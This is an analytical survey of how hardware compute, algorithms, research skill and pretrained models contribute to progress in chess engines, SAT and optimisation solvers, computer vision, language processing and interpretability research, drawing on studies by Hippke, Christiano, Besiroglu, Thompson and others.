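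Hippke reached a similar conclusion from Elo ratings, but the calculation is questionable. Eight times the compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. The gap between the two versions was 379 points in a rating list that compares many engines, and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which exaggerate gains because they match new versions against old ones. Hippke divided 189 by each gap and concluded that compute explains 30 to 50 per cent of progress.

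However, both gaps appear to compare the engines with equal compute. If so, each gap comes entirely from software, and the gain from faster computers has to be added to it. Hardware would then account for 189 of 568 points, or 33 per cent, using the smaller gap, and 23 per cent using the larger one. All of these results come from games of 30 seconds or less, and Hippke only assumed that they would hold for longer ones.

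Since version 12, Stockfish has used a neural network by default to judge positions. Hippke counted only the compute each engine used during play, so any compute used to train the network appears as a software gain.

### Christiano's objection

Hippke ran the second test because the AI researcher Paul Christiano had asked for it. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Christiano offered prizes of up to $10,000 for a convincing swap experiment. He argued that chess engines had improved through better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Programmers write for the machines they expect people to use, so a modern engine may beat an old one on a modern computer partly because its programmers could assume plenty of memory and many processor cores.

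Christiano proposed two matches to separate improvement in chess software from adaptation to newer hardware. The first would run the old engine on its original hardware and find how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. This measures improvement at the task the old engine was built for. The second would run the new engine on its own hardware and find how much compute the old engine needs to match it. This measures the same improvement plus the new engine's adaptation to its hardware.

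For illustration, Christiano supposed that the new engine might win with 1 per cent of the old hardware, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware. Software would have become 100 times more efficient by the first comparison and 10,000 times by the second. The extra factor of 100 comes from adapting the software to bigger computers. It would have been useless without them, so it shouldn't be added to a hardware gain as if the two were independent.

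A new engine adapted to bigger machines also looks worse on a small one unless somebody reverses the adaptation. As a rough indication of the effect's size, Carlini found that optimising Stockfish for the Pentium Pro added 350 points at one second per move and 100 at ten seconds. Without that work, Carlini would have underestimated what modern methods could do on a 1995 computer. Christiano had wanted a dedicated team to keep improving engines for tiny computers, and Claude did some of the work such a team would have done.

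Progress in Go depends more obviously on bigger computers. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo, a Go engine built on a neural network, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core even when it barely looks ahead, while older engines couldn't reach that level on large computing clusters. A swap test that counted only the compute used during play would attribute nearly all of this improvement to software. But training such a network on 20-year-old hardware would have been hopeless, so the commenter credited hardware. Both accounts are partly right, since the improvement required both the algorithm and the machines.

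Writing in *The future of computer chess* on a computer chess forum in October 2025, Matovic called this co-evolution and thought that nobody could separate hardware progress from software progress. That seems too pessimistic, because Christiano's two matches can measure how much the contributions of hardware and software overlap, even if nobody can assign the overlap to either one.

Another commenter objected that chess may be a poor guide to the rest of AI, since it has an unusually long history and consistent ratings only because progress was slow and steady, without a single breakthrough that solved the problem. Christiano replied that one should study several fields and compare them.

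### Better software also takes compute

Swap tests measure the compute that runs a finished engine. They don't measure the experiment compute that its developers used to find improvements, which is considerable for Stockfish. According to McShane's *Tech mate*, Stockfish's volunteer developers have used Fishtest since 2013 to send each proposed change to the computers of Stockfish users around the world. The changed engine plays thousands of games there, and only the best changes go into the program.

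The number of games has to be large because most changes to a mature engine make little difference, and luck affects the result of every match. By the Elo formula, a version with a change worth 2 Elo points should score about 50.3 per cent against the old one. If half the games are drawn, the developers need about 60,000 games before the expected gain is twice the typical error from chance. A change worth 20 points would need only about 600. An improvement half as large takes four times as many games to detect.

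As an engine approaches the limit of its design, the remaining improvements get smaller, so developers need more compute for each one. With fewer donated computers, they would have to wait longer for results, test fewer ideas, or accept some changes that do nothing.

Software accounted for well over half of Stockfish's gain between 2013 and 2021, but developers used a lot of compute to produce that software, so progress in a field can be limited by compute even when most of its gains come from algorithms.

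### Solvers for logic and planning

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a logical formula and looks for true-or-false values for its variables that make it true. For the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)", setting A and C to true and B to false works. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs, where a formula may have a huge number of variables.

Trying every combination of values soon becomes impractical, because each new variable doubles the number of combinations. A computer 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more variables this way in the same time. A better algorithm can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once, so algorithms should matter a great deal here.

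*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared 20-year-old solvers on new computers with modern solvers on 20-year-old computers. It found that progress in algorithms had at least as much impact as progress in hardware. These two combinations are the crossed cases of the swap experiment, so comparing them shows which side contributed more on average, but not how much of the gain needed both better algorithms and better hardware.

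Results for SAT also depend on which formulas people choose. According to AI Impacts' summary of Grace's study, improvement varied widely between problems, and surveys that chose their problems afterwards found much faster progress. A new method may solve one family of formulas in seconds and not help with another, whereas a better chess engine usually plays better against all opponents.

Linear programming (LP) means finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are linear, such as how much of each product a factory should make with a fixed number of machine-hours. In mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to buy. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares old and new solvers for both. Its baseline is a "virtual best" solver of 2001,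 according to *most cited paper euro journal computational optimization 2022*, a notice from ZIB, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work. For each problem, this baseline uses the result of whichever old solver did best, which makes the old software look as good as possible.

| | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP | about 20 times | about 9 times | about 180 times |
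| MILP | about 20 times | about 50 times | about 1,000 times |

The speedups from hardware and algorithms multiply, so we can compare them by counting doublings, as with Stockfish. Algorithms accounted for about 42 per cent of the doublings in linear programming and about 57 per cent in mixed-integer linear programming. Koch and colleagues warn that these are averages, and that results differ greatly between problems.

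They also say that these figures considerably underestimate progress in algorithms. Modern solvers finish many problems within seconds that old ones could not solve in a reasonable time. A speed-up is the old time divided by the new time, so it cannot be calculated for those problems. Hippke had the same difficulty with Rebel. In both cases the measurement fails where software has improved most, so the true share for algorithms is probably higher than in the table.

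### When an AI agent rewrites the program

Carlini's experiment also measured the effect of an AI tool on an old program. After Claude added modern features, Crafty's rating rose from 2,400 to 3,000 on the same computer with the same ten seconds per move. On the Pentium, Crafty gained 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, gaining 600 points from compute alone would take about 30 times as much. At the historical rate of 242 points, it would take about 300 times as much.

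People had already developed the features Claude added, over decades, and had described many of them in public, so this does not show that Claude can discover new chess algorithms. Claude did do real programming work in fitting those features into an old program and a small memory. Matovic, who had found his own program painfully slow on an Atari home computer, thought that moving modern methods to such limited hardware would challenge even a skilled programmer.

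Chess engines suit coding agents because an agent can check much of its own work. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate* notes that exact reference counts of legal moves are available online, so an agent can compare its engine's counts with them and find errors without human help. Playing strength is harder to check. The agents had estimated their engines' ratings in different ways, so the study tested every engine against the same opponents under the same time limits.

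SAT solvers share some of these advantages. If a solver returns a solution, another program can check it almost instantly by putting the values into the formula. Showing that no solution exists takes a longer proof, but programs can check that too. An agent could therefore change a solver many times and reject every version that gives wrong answers.

Testing whether a correct solver is also faster takes more compute. Running one version on 400 difficult formulas, with a limit of an hour for each, could take up to 400 processor-hours. An agent that proposes ten times as many versions as a human programmer would need ten times as many tests, unless it is better at predicting which versions will work. The same applies to Stockfish, where detecting a 2-point improvement takes the same number of games whether a person or an agent wrote it. Coding agents may make these fields tool-bound for a while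 by adding known methods that people never had time to implement. After that, testing could limit progress more than programming does.

### Returns to research effort

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, asked how much software progress a given amount of research effort produces. They used a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced for growth in the whole economy:

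(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is software efficiency, and the left side is its growth rate. I is research input and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much faster progress becomes when more effort goes in at once. It can be below 1 because researchers may duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises, and is unrelated to the compute elasticity called β earlier.

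Their main quantity is r = λ/β, the *returns to research effort*. If I grows at a steady rate, the falling term A^(−β) and the rising term I^λ must cancel out for A's growth rate to stay constant. This means β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of I, so A grows r times as fast as I. If a field had always had twice as much research input, its software would in the long run be 2^r times as efficient.

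For chess, Erdil and colleagues measured research input by the number of Fishtest tests per day and estimated r at 0.825. At that value, doubling the daily tests would make Stockfish about 1.8 times as efficient in the long run. For the other fields they gave 90 per cent intervals, the ranges of r that remain plausible given the data and the model. The last column is calculated from these intervals.

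| Field | 90% interval for r | Long-run effect of doubling research input |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.821 to 2.420 | 1.8 to 5.4 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.459 to 3.673 | 1.4 to 13 times |
| SAT solvers | 1.279 to 6.897 | 2.4 to 119 times |
| Linear programming | 0.245 to 3.095 | 1.2 to 8.5 times |

These intervals are too wide to rank the four fields. Any value of r between 1.279 and 2.420 lies inside all of them, so the data are compatible with equal returns in all four fields. The chess estimate is below the whole SAT interval, which suggests higher returns in SAT solving. It is inside the other three intervals, but only just inside the one for vision.

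The estimate of r is uncertain largely because research input is hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues point out that for chess one could count only the people working on the best engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. A small new group usually grows much faster than the wider field. Since r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input, choosing an input that grew by 10 per cent a year instead of 20 would double the estimate. Erdil and colleagues also found that a model using data on research input often fits no better than one that assumes effort has no effect. Effort presumably does matter, but the available data are too few or too poor to show how much.

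Because r describes the return to research input as a whole, we could not tell whether a field is compute-bound even if we knew r exactly. Two fields could both have r = 1 even if one makes progress through people working out proofs and the other through thousands of GPU experiments, and a chip shortage would hurt only the second.

The choice of input can also hide the role of compute. Counting only researchers while their experiment compute is also growing attributes the compute's contribution to them and makes r too high. The number of Fishtest tests combines ideas with compute, because each test needs somebody to propose a change and many computers to play the games. Separating the two would require knowing how Stockfish's progress changes when the number of donated computers changes and the number of developers stays the same.

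## Computer vision: how much more progress comes from more compute

Unlike Stockfish, computer vision has records of many teams working on the same few tasks with very different amounts of compute. From 2012 onwards, these teams published results on the same test images, so researchers can check whether teams with more compute made more progress than similar teams in the same year. Besiroglu and colleagues did this for two tasks by fitting a production function.

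One task was image classification, in which a program names the object in a picture. The usual test is ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. The other was object detection, in which the program finds each object in a picture and draws a box around it. The usual test is Microsoft's MS COCO, which has 328,000 images.

Leading computer vision systems took far more compute to train in 2019 than in 2012. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, trained on two GPUs for five or six days. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2019 a leading system called NoisyStudent needed six days on about 1,000 TPUs, Google's AI chips. Better chips explain part of such growth, but much of it came from running more machines for longer, which raises costs roughly in proportion.

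### Measuring progress, compute and skill

Besiroglu and colleagues collected 151 models from 2012 to 2021 and used 136 of them in their calculations. They measured the progress each model represented by comparing its accuracy with that of a baseline, meaning the older models that researchers were using for comparison at the time. A simple subtraction would treat a rise from 50 to 51 per cent like a rise from 98 to 99, although the second removes half of the remaining errors. They used this formula instead:

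g = ln(P / P₀) + ln((1 − P₀) / (1 − P))

P is the new model's accuracy and P₀ is the baseline's. The first term measures the proportional rise in correct answers, and the second measures the proportional fall in errors. If accuracy rises from 76 to 80 per cent, g is 0.051 + 0.182, or about 0.23. A rise from 92 to 96 per cent gives 0.74, so the same four-point gain counts about three times as much.

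Few papers state how much compute a model took to train, so Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it in two ways. In the first, they counted the operations needed to pass one image through the network and tripled that number, because learning from the image takes about twice as many operations as the pass itself. They then multiplied by the number of images the network processed during training. In the second, they multiplied the GPUs' running time by their speed in practice. For example, five GPUs that can each do 10 trillion operations a second, but manage only 30 per cent of that in practice, perform about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in two days.

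The researchers' skill was harder to measure. Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict each paper's citations and the prestige of the journal or conference that published it. The network reduced the researchers' publication records and their institutions' rankings and grants to a single number, then based its predictions on that number. Besiroglu and colleagues used it as their measure of a team's skill. On papers the network had not seen, the number explained more than 55 per cent of the variation in citations and journal quality, roughly four to five times as much as common measures such as past citations.

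They then fitted this equation:

ln g = year effect + β · ln C + γ · ln S + controls + error

C is compute, S is skill, β is again the compute elasticity, and γ is the skill elasticity. The year effect covers whatever all teams shared in a given year, such as published methods and software. The controls record whether a team used extra training data and whether it was re-implementing an older model. Because the year effect is included, β is estimated from comparisons between teams that published in the same year and excludes the general improvement between 2012 and 2021.

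### What twice the compute brings

Besiroglu and colleagues estimated each elasticity with and without a time trend. The standard errors, in brackets, show how much each estimate would typically vary by chance. The last column is calculated from the elasticities.

| Task | Models | β without trend | β with trend | Extra progress from twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 96 | 0.111 (0.021) | 0.140 (0.029) | 8–10% |
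| Object detection | 40 | 0.246 (0.106) | 0.253 (0.090) | about 19% |
| Both tasks pooled | 136 | 0.145 (0.022) | 0.176 (0.017) | 11–13% |

Compute helps in both tasks, but each doubling adds little. At an elasticity of 0.111, the team that raised accuracy from 76 to 80 per cent would have reached about 80.3 per cent with twice the compute and about 81.1 per cent with ten times the compute.

Detection looks more than twice as responsive to compute as classification, but the evidence for a difference is weak. Without the trend, the two elasticities differ by 0.135, with a standard error of about 0.108. The difference is about 1.25 standard errors (about 1.2 with the trend), and researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance. The detection estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 40 models, whose compute varied by a factor of about 100, compared with about 10,000 for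 the classifiers.

Besiroglu and colleagues repeated the analysis after grouping the models into periods of 6, 12 and 18 months, and detection had the higher elasticity each time. This agreement adds little evidence, because all three groupings use the same 40 detectors. They also repeated the analysis with each possible set of three detectors removed in turn, 9,880 sets in all, and the estimates mostly stayed close together. A few unusual models are unlikely to explain the result, but this test can't make up for the small sample.

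They report that a likelihood ratio test favours one pooled equation over separate equations for the two tasks. The test checks whether separate equations fit the data enough better to justify their extra terms. The published numbers only partly support the reported result. In the main tables, the log likelihoods of the two separate equations without a trend (higher means a better fit) add up to −92.1, against −106.6 for the pooled equation, a gap large enough that the usual test would favour separate equations. For what should be the same pooled equation, a later table gives an elasticity of 0.132 instead of 0.145 and a log likelihood of −87.3, which favours pooling. Whichever table is right, the test covers all the terms at once, so comparing the two values of β directly shows better whether compute matters more in detection.

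All these figures come from the January 2023 version of the preprint. Research Professional News (2024) reported that the study was published in *Research Policy*, and some figures may differ in that version. The data end in 2021, and the elasticities may have changed since then.

### Compute compared with skill

In the pooled data, the elasticity with respect to skill is 0.278 without the trend and 0.298 with it, nearly twice the elasticity with respect to compute. But this comparison can't settle whether better researchers matter more than more GPUs because skill, like tool quality, has no natural unit, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge. If they had squared every team's skill score, the order of the teams would be the same and the equation would fit equally well, but the skill elasticity would fall by half, and compute would look slightly more important than skill.

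The same problem affects their estimate of how a laboratory should divide its budget. Using β/(β+γ), they calculate that compute should take between 29 and 44 per cent of spending, whereas equipment takes between 3 and 20 per cent in most American science and engineering. The pooled share without the trend is 34 per cent, but it would be 51 per cent if the skill scores were squared. Compute's share may well be high in vision research, but the exact figure depends on an arbitrary choice of scale for skill.

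Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution, and found values very close to 1, which fits the simple production function. But their approximation is accurate only near σ = 1, so this is a weak test of whether σ is far from 1. The result also depends on the scale used to measure skill.

### Failed experiments, missing records and causality

Besiroglu and colleagues counted only the compute for each model's final training run, not for the experiments that came before it. If every team's total were ten times its final run, the estimated elasticity would be the same, because multiplying every figure by ten leaves the proportions unchanged. If the multiple varies at random between teams, the estimated elasticity is too low.

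The multiple could also depend on the size of the final run. Suppose a team makes its final run ten times larger but needs only five times as much compute in total, because it has to run fewer trials at that size. At the pooled elasticity of 0.145, its progress is 40 per cent faster. Measured against the fivefold increase in total compute, the elasticity would be about 0.21. The published figure measures the return to training compute, and the return to experiment compute could be quite different.

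The data omit some failures, because teams rarely publish a model that does worse than its predecessors. The equation could not include such a model anyway, because a negative g has no logarithm. If teams with little compute fail more often, omitting these failures makes compute look less useful than it is.

Many successful models are missing too, because their papers give too little detail. Thompson and colleagues found 166 models tested on ImageNet, but could work out the operations for one pass through the network for only 62 of them and the training hardware for only 43. For MS COCO they found 95 models and could work out these figures for 27 and 33, respectively. Besiroglu and colleagues suspect that researchers who report compute tend to use more of it, and more efficiently. This would make Besiroglu and colleagues' elasticity estimates too high, though they expect the effect to be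 small.

A harder problem is that GPUs were not assigned at random. A laboratory may test ideas on a small scale first and run only the promising ones on its large cluster. The models that got more compute would then have done better even on equal hardware, and the estimated effect of compute would include the effect of better ideas. The skill measure corrects for this only partly, because it covers the authors' records but not the quality of the idea. It also includes their institutions' rankings and grants, which may correlate with access to GPUs, so some of compute's effect may be counted as skill.

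Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study of research equipment that comes closer to an experiment. Helmers and Overman studied the effect of building the Diamond Light Source, a particle accelerator in the UK that produces intense light for studying materials. Scientists nearby increased their output relative to those elsewhere in the country. A similar study in vision could follow research groups before and after their universities bought large GPU clusters.

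### How much past progress came from compute

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, asked how much of the improvement on ImageNet came from compute, data and algorithms. They used 124 models and a formula in which accuracy depends on *effective* compute and *effective* data, meaning the actual amounts adjusted for better algorithms. For example, a new method that needs half as much compute to reach the same accuracy doubles effective compute.

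They divided up the gain between two models by averaging over orders, as with the chess engines and computers, though three inputs give six orders instead of two. These are some of the results:

| Change of model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no increase |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

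Algorithms and compute contributed about equally to progress in computer vision overall, though the larger share shifted from algorithms to compute over time. Better algorithms reduced the need for compute much more than the need for data. They doubled effective compute about every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months, so a year of algorithmic progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by between 1.4 and 8.

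Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the halving time depends on the target accuracy. In their model, it is 7.7 months for 60 per cent accuracy but less than a month for 88 per cent. The measured saving is enormous at 88 per cent because early networks might not have reached that accuracy with any amount of compute.

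Some of the gain credited to algorithms also depends on bigger computers, as Christiano had argued for chess. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a test in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques to a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Its error rate fell by more than half without extra compute or data. But a small vision transformer, a newer design, performed poorly when he gave it as little compute as the 1989 network.

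### Predicting accuracy from compute

Thompson and colleagues plotted the error rates of published models against their compute. For ImageNet, they first measured compute as the number of operations in one pass through the network. Models with half the error rate used about 500 (2⁹) times as many operations.

The paper compares this with a theoretical minimum. According to statistical theory, halving the error takes at least four times as much data. A deep network needs more parameters (the numbers it adjusts during training) as its data grow, so it also needs four times as many parameters. Training compute rises with the product of the two, so it must grow at least 16 times. The large gap between 16 and 500 suggests that better algorithms could still save a great deal of compute.

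In the first version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, from July 2020, compute explains 43 per cent of the variance in ImageNet performance. Besiroglu and colleagues quote 71 per cent from the same work, presumably from a later version. A revised version covers 1,527 papers, up from 1,058. The large gap between the two percentages is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

Even an exact percentage would not show how much extra compute helps. Explained variance measures how well compute predicts a model's accuracy, and that depends on how much compute varies between models. If every team had used the same amount, compute would explain none of the variance, even if doubling it would have made every model more accurate.

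A small elasticity is compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's finding that compute produced nearly half of the gain. The compute used for the largest image classifiers doubled about every nine months, according to Besiroglu and colleagues, or grew about 5,000-fold over nine years. At an elasticity of 0.111, that would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Compute contributed so much because researchers increased it so greatly, so a forecaster who expects slower growth in compute should expect a smaller contribution.

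The two formulas also give different predictions for a single team. When Thompson and colleagues used training hardware as their measure, halving the ImageNet error was associated with about 2¹⁴ times the compute. By this estimate, a team at 80 per cent accuracy could expect to reach about 81 per cent by doubling its compute, compared with 80.3 per cent in the earlier example. In Thompson and colleagues' formula, extra compute reduces the team's entire remaining error by a percentage. In Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, it increases only the team's improvement over the baseline, which is usually small. Thompson and colleagues also did not control for the teams' skill, so better researchers may account for some of the larger effect they found.

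### Networks that another team has already trained

The two studies disagree about object detection. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates suggest that detection responds more to compute than classification does. Thompson and colleagues find the opposite when they measure compute by training hardware. In their results, doubling compute lowers the error rate by about 1.4 per cent in detection and 4.8 per cent in classification. One reason may be that detection scores depend on how well the boxes fit as well as on the labels, so the same percentage fall in error means something different in each task. Another may be how detectors use existing networks.

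Researchers building an object detector usually start from a network already trained to classify ImageNet pictures, called the backbone. They add parts that locate objects and train the combined network on MS COCO. The backbone is an AI tool that took its own compute to train earlier.

Besiroglu and colleagues do not say whether their figures for detectors include this earlier compute. They probably leave most of it out, because they count only the final training run, and a paper about a detector normally describes the detector's own training. They record whether a model or its backbone used extra data, but only as yes or no, and they don't count ImageNet as extra. Readers can't use that record to tell a small backbone from one that took a hundred times as much compute.

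Leaving out the compute used to train a backbone can make a team that builds on an existing tool appear to use little compute. Suppose one team trains a detector from scratch with 1,000 units of compute. Another takes a backbone that took 900 units to train, adds 100 units of its own, and reaches the same accuracy. The first team would appear to have used ten times as much compute for no extra progress, so the elasticity would appear to be zero, even though both detectors took 1,000 units in total.

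The estimate would correctly measure what teams gain from more compute of their own if they all used the same backbone. But backbones improve, and the equation has no term for them, so it doesn't count the gain as an effect of tools. If every team adopts a better backbone in the same year, the year effect absorbs the gain. If only some teams do, the estimated elasticity for compute can include it.

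In that case the error is in the opposite direction. Better backbones are often larger, so each training image takes more operations. Suppose a team switches to a backbone that doubles the team's training compute, and its improvement over the baseline grows by 19 per cent. The equation would give an elasticity of 0.25, almost exactly the estimate for detection, even if training the old backbone for twice as long would have produced no gain.

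## Language processing and robotics: starting from models that others trained

Most object detectors start from a network that someone else trained. Natural language processing (NLP), the study of programs that handle human language, has taken this practice much further, and many language researchers now start with a model they could not have afforded to train. Robotics researchers have begun to do the same, but they also need records of robots moving, which neither chips nor existing models fully supply.

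### From training a system to borrowing one

Until about 2018, a group that wanted a program to separate favourable film reviews from hostile ones would collect labelled reviews and train a network on them. It would train another network for translation. The group did nearly all the computation itself and reused little besides published methods and word vectors, which are ready-made lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. It often wrote its own software too. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), and one recalled spending about 90 per cent of the time rewriting methods from other people's papers.

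In 2018 Google released BERT, a model that had learned to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles. A research group could then fine-tune BERT, which meant adding a small output layer and continuing the training on the group's own labelled data, such as reviews. BERT's developers, Devlin and colleagues, trained the larger version for four days on 16 of Google's Cloud TPUs, or 1,536 TPU-hours. They said that anyone starting from the released model could reproduce their results in at most an hour on one Cloud TPU. In 2021, according to Gururaja and colleagues, 46.7 per cent of the papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, cited BERT, though not all of them used it.

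Researchers also began to reshape their problems to suit the models. *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (2021) followed common language tasks from 2012 to 2021 and found that researchers changed how they set up a task more often once pretrained models existed. For example, they can turn review classification into a fill-in-the-blank task by adding "The film was ___" to each review and checking whether the model assigns a higher probability to "great" or "terrible".

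With larger models, a written instruction, or prompt, is often enough. The researcher sends it to a company's model over the internet and pays for each piece of text processed. The group doesn't train a model and may not own a GPU. It benefits from the model's original training and from the later training that taught the model to follow instructions, and its fees pay for the use of the company's chips. Some interviewees had taught students with no background in computer science to build language programs this way.

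### The size of the inheritance

We can estimate how much a group gains by starting from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words and parts of words. For the group's own hardware, we can use a figure from *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which collected GPU details from papers at three leading NLP conferences. Among the 2025 papers that gave enough detail, the median peak speed was 1,248 trillion operations per second, equal to that of four NVIDIA A100 chips.

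A model like this needs about two operations per parameter to process a token and about six to train on it. The last column assumes that the four chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

| Work | Tokens | Operations | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model from scratch | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | about 46 years |
| Fine-tune it with three passes over 10,000 texts of 500 tokens | 15 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | about 24 minutes |
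| Ask it 10,000 questions, at 1,000 tokens each | 10 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | about 5 minutes |

Fine-tuning takes a millionth of the compute because it uses a millionth of the tokens. (Writing answers uses chips less efficiently than reading does, so the questions would take longer in practice.)

In a real project, researchers repeat such runs many times with different settings and data. Five hundred fine-tuning runs would take a little over eight days, and twice as many GPUs would save about four of them. Respondents to Hao and colleagues' survey reported a median project length of 123 days. Even if all other work stopped during the runs, doubling the compute would make such a project only about 3.5 per cent faster, an elasticity of about 0.05. The figure would be higher for a group that adapts much larger models or trains them by trial and error. The estimate also assumes that the group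 keeps the same project, but the survey answers suggest that researchers with more GPUs would choose different ones.

### How many papers reuse models, and which ones

In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined about 520,000 papers that cite foundation models and used the text around each citation to judge whether the researchers had used the model or only mentioned it. In 2024, 38 per cent of papers in linguistics and 19 per cent in computer science used or adapted a foundation model, compared with about 1.5 per cent across all of science. These figures miss researchers who used a model but did not cite it at the point where they described using it.

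Reuse is also common when natural scientists apply deep learning. *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse* (2026) identified 4,656 natural-science papers that use deep learning and found that 1,833, or 39 per cent, reused a trained model. Of these, 1,329 adapted the model to their own purpose.

Scientists use much smaller models than developers build. Trišović and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the models adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, while nearly three-quarters of the models built that year had more. The average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average adopted one. In linguistics, the models were on average 3.3 years old when the papers using them appeared.

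*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75 per cent of downloads. Automated software tests inflate the count for small models, so their share of actual use may be lower. Small models may be good enough for many purposes, but a shortage of compute probably also contributes to their popularity. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one good GPU. A model with 400 billion takes up 800 gigabytes, which would fill ten 80-gigabyte GPUs and leave no memory for processing text. A group's own compute therefore limits which existing models it can run, so compute and existing tools are partly complements.

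The hardware in language papers has improved quickly, but not nearly as quickly as the compute behind the largest models has grown. The median hardware speed that Chen and colleagues calculated rose about 14-fold between 2020 and 2025, mostly because researchers got newer chips and moderately more of them. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study that Google DeepMind commissioned, gives a growth rate of four to five times a year for the compute used to train the leading models, which would compound to 1,000- to 3,000-fold over the same five years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second counts total operations, which also rise when developers train for longer. Still, a gap this large means that training a leading model has become much harder for the typical language group.

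Chen and colleagues found that papers about AI agents, models that write code, and language modelling used the most powerful hardware. Papers on syntax, sentiment and the structure of conversations used less powerful hardware. Hao and colleagues' categories were too broad to show such differences within language research.

Papers that used more GPU capability received only slightly more citations. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful GPUs had at least 84 per cent of the total GPU capability but no more than 32 per cent of the citations. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for differences such as topic and year, a tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank, or about one point per doubling. This does not measure how much progress extra compute causes, because citations measure attention and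 the GPUs were not assigned at random. Only 38.5 per cent of the papers reported both the type and number of GPUs, and none of the figures account for how long the GPUs ran.

The relationship may be weak partly because a count of GPUs, like the figures for object detectors, leaves out the compute used to train the model a group started from. In Trišović and colleagues' data, papers that used a model ten times as large received about 1.2 times as many citations. But better-funded groups may use larger models, so this does not show that model size caused the difference.

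### Interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained models, so it depends on them as objects of study as well as tools. Some of this work needs very little compute. In probing, for example, a researcher runs sentences through a model, records the numbers inside one of its layers, and trains a small classifier to tell from those numbers whether each sentence's subject is singular or plural. If the classifier succeeds, that layer contains the information, although the model may not use it.

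Such work requires access to the model's weights, or parameters. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, conclude that open weights are enough to answer many questions about a model's internal workings, but that a closed model, which gives users only its output, never is. A group without the GPUs to run a large open model can use the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service funded by the US National Science Foundation that gives researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open models.

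Researchers who study how a model acquired an ability often need its training data or checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Both are public for Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models. To test whether a finding depends on the random numbers used at the start of training, researchers need several copies of the model trained from different starting points, and they have to train these themselves if nobody has released them. Training a small Pythia model with 160 million parameters on 300 billion tokens would take about a week on the four A100s from the earlier example. Ten copies would take more than two months, and doubling the compute would halve that time.

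Other methods need a lot of compute because researchers have to train new networks to analyse the old one. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal numbers into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The hope is that people can interpret each feature separately. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained hundreds of these autoencoders for the company's Gemma 2 models and reported using more than a fifth of the compute that had trained GPT-3. The same four A100s would need about four years to do that much computation. DeepMind then released the autoencoders, so a university group can now study Gemma's features without training its own. Compute can therefore limit the laboratory that makes such a tool, while the people who use it depend mainly on what has been released.

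### Depending on other people's models

A researcher who uses a company's closed model may be unable to repeat the work later. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, in which performance differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the numbers in the original test were all prime, so a model that had merely switched from usually answering "yes" to usually answering "no" would appear to have lost an ability. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can now use them to investigate this.

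Keeping old versions available would solve only part of the problem. A company may add hidden instructions, filters or a web search around its language model, and outside researchers can't tell which part produced an answer. Michaelov and colleagues still accept closed models for some purposes. For example, if a model produces a mathematical proof and somebody checks it, the proof stays valid even when the model is no longer available.

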